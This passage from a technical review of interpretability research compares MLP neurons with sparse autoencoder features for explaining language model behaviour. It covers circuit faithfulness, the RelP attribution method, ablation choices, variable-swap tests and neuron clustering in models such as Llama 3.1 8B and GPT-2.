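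Shafran and colleagues ran a separate experiment on GPT-2 Large, which was not in this steering comparison, amplifying neurons from the features for the seven days of the week. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven features raised every day name's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group couldn't represent this arrangement, because the shared neurons belong to every day.

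Steering provides causal evidence that a feature can change the output as its description predicts, but doesn't show that the model relies on the feature without intervention. Suppose an output equals x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is almost zero on real text. Setting x₂ to 10 changes the output a great deal, even though x₂ contributes almost nothing to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The scores also don't measure how much of the layer's effect the features capture together, and would stay the same if the 100 features missed half of it. Measuring this would require replacing A with ZY, running the rest of the model and comparing the outputs, as ICE's fidelity test does for image classifiers. In later layers, the steering test is partly circular, because the descriptions come from the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. Adding a direction that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon"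 will tend to produce text about France, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### Fewer than 100 features or about 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues used circuits to compare SAE features with neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested four types of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents".

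They scored each component with integrated gradients, using ten steps between its activations on the two sentences. They kept the components with the largest scores and measured faithfulness on new sentences. They left the first layers intact because components there respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

Fewer than 100 nodes in the sparse autoencoder (SAE) circuits accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Ablating a few SAE features eliminated the behaviour, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. People also rated the SAE features as more interpretable.

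Faithfulness seems to vary widely around this average, depending on the sentence type. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Their definition of a neuron covers any coordinate of the vectors they studied, including MLP outputs and the residual stream, whether or not a non-linear function acts on that coordinate. It therefore doesn't refer to the MLP activations that SNMF factorises.

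### Counting neurons before the output matrix

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the MLP activations a as well as the outputs W_V a. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates.

To see why the difference can be so large, suppose a single neuron is active, with output vector v = (1, −2, 1, 3). A circuit of neurons needs one node to include its effect, but a circuit of output coordinates needs four. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations do better than output coordinates because σ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing similar happens to the output coordinates.

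With integrated gradients, SAE features still needed somewhat fewer nodes than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method based on layer-wise relevance propagation. Like a simple gradient method, RelP multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by a gradient, but it computes the gradient on a linearised copy of the model. For example, Llama's activation function is x·σ(x), where σ here is the logistic function. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, but the ordinary gradient times the input is 0.93. RelP treats σ(x) as the constant 0.73, so the gradient times the input equals the output.

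RelP also corrects the scores that gradient times input gives to products. For 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to 6.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of the behaviour. RelP improved the SAE circuits for MLP outputs only slightly and did not improve those for the residual stream, so changing the attribution method altered the comparison between groupings. A circuit consists of the highest-scoring components, so a method that ranks unimportant neurons too highly makes the circuit larger than necessary.

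Mueller and colleagues found that the best attribution method also depends on the task. They compared two versions of integrated gradients, one that interpolates between inputs and one that interpolates between activations. They scored each by the area between its faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. On a set of easy science questions with Llama, interpolating between inputs scored 0.11 and interpolating between activations scored 0.30. On a task about names with Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, interpolating between activations was slightly better (0.01 against 0.02).

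Measuring each edge's exact effect separately gave a much worse score of 0.49 in the same test with Qwen, where random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain the result. But even exact separate effects can fail to predict a joint effect, as with min(1, x₁ + x₂).

### Reconstruction errors and ablation values

An SAE never rebuilds a layer's activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues add the missing part to the circuit as an error node, so that the features and the error together equal the original activation. In their SAEs, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

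An error node makes a circuit look smaller than it is, because it counts as one component although it is a whole vector. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, its error would be the entire activation, and a circuit with one error node for each place in the model would have a faithfulness of 1. Marks and colleagues accept that error nodes can't fairly be compared with neurons, and they also tested circuits without them. Removing the errors in the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance, while removing those in the MLPs and attention did less harm.

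Arora and colleagues also allowed error nodes in the SAE circuits. Neuron circuits don't need them, because neurons are the model's own components and leave no reconstruction error. If anything, the error nodes helped the SAEs, which strengthens the finding that neurons performed equally well.

The size of a circuit also depends on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every sentence and the output depends on it. Ablating it to its mean leaves it at 5, so the circuit can omit it, but ablating it to zero changes the output, so the circuit has to include it. Both agreement studies ablated to the mean over sentences with the same structure, so the 200 neurons account for the difference between singular and plural but not for everything the model needs to produce a verb. Ablating to zero would probably make neuron circuits grow more than SAE circuits,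 since most SAE features are already zero on most inputs.

A third choice is counterfactual ablation, which replaces the activation with its value on a partner sentence. Mueller and colleagues compared it with mean ablation and with replacement values fitted to do the least harm. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 Small has to complete with "Mary". The distance between the circuits' behaviour and the model's was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with the fitted values.

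However, they tested all the circuits with counterfactual ablation, which gave the first method an advantage. In a small model whose true circuit they knew, the order reversed. A true edge scored higher than a false one 78% of the time with mean ablation and 73% of the time with counterfactual ablation. These tests compared ways of finding circuits and did not compare neurons with SAE features, but they show that a circuit can do well mainly because it was selected and tested with the same kind of ablation.

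### Swapping one variable at a time

Mueller and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a test that doesn't involve circuits. The test starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes. When adding 17 and 25, for example, the model might store whether to carry a one. The researchers then set the neurons or SAE features that supposedly hold this variable to the values they have for 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right and these neurons or features do hold the variable, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

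They trained a mask to select coordinates, principal components or SAE features. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions guided by the hypothesis. The table shows scores averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variable | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, multiple choice | 66% | 53% | 58% | 77% |
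| Position of the answer, science questions | 69% | 72% | 55% | 74% |
| Carrying a one | 47% | 37% | 38% | 54% |
| Continent of a city | 68% | 62% | 64% | 75% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 48% | 50% | 58% |
| Language of a city | 58% | 53% | 55% | 63% |

Single coordinates beat SAE features on all six variables. They also did better on average in all ten other comparisons, which covered Gemma and another variable in Llama. At each method's best layer, the gap was often smaller, and SAE features led by one percentage point in three of the 16 cases.

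The coordinates here belong to the residual stream, where circuits had to be large in the agreement tests. The two results are compatible because this score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask selects, so a mask that selects 2,000 can score as well as one that selects two. The test also doesn't establish that coordinates are the best units, because DAS found directions that did better on every variable in the table. The weakness seems to come from the particular directions that the SAEs learned.

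### Clusters of neurons

Two hundred neurons are still too many to read as an explanation, and Arora and colleagues call for principled ways of clustering them. In a case study, they asked a Llama model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital".

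They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's first answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The sixth group, "state", did not change the first answer. One neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These results are good evidence about what the neurons do, but not about whether these are the best groups, since the experiment didn't compare them with other ways of dividing the same 23 neurons.

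In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) automate the clustering in GPT-2 Large. They average the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences about a concept, then feed the average back into the model as if it were an input. For each MLP neuron, they measure how much zeroing it changes the log-probabilities of words related to the concept, skipping the layers in between.

Zeroing a single neuron chosen this way, one for female stereotypes, lowered the model's accuracy at identifying women in short biographies from 95.1% to 13.9%, while its accuracy for men barely changed (98.4% to 97.6%). The result for hate speech is less specific. Zeroing ten neurons pushed the correct last token of hateful sentences down to about 15,000th place in the model's ranking. Damage that severe could mean that the neurons matter for predicting any text, and testing them on harmless sentences would help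 settle this.

For the cluster intervention, Kavuri and colleagues use k-means to group neurons by their activations on the concept's average vector. They choose the cluster whose neurons have the largest average effect on the related words, zero all of its neurons at once, and repeat the procedure with different numbers of clusters. The aim is to find neurons that have little effect individually but a large effect together.

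However, the clustering uses only one number per neuron. Two neurons in different layers can share a cluster because both have an activation of 0.3, even if one promotes insults and the other promotes commas. FD-CAM compares whole activation maps, and SNMF uses activations on many tokens, so both use much more information about which neurons respond together. Comparing a NEAT cluster with random sets of neurons of the same size, matched for their individual effects, would show whether the clustering finds neurons that work together or just neurons with large individual effects.
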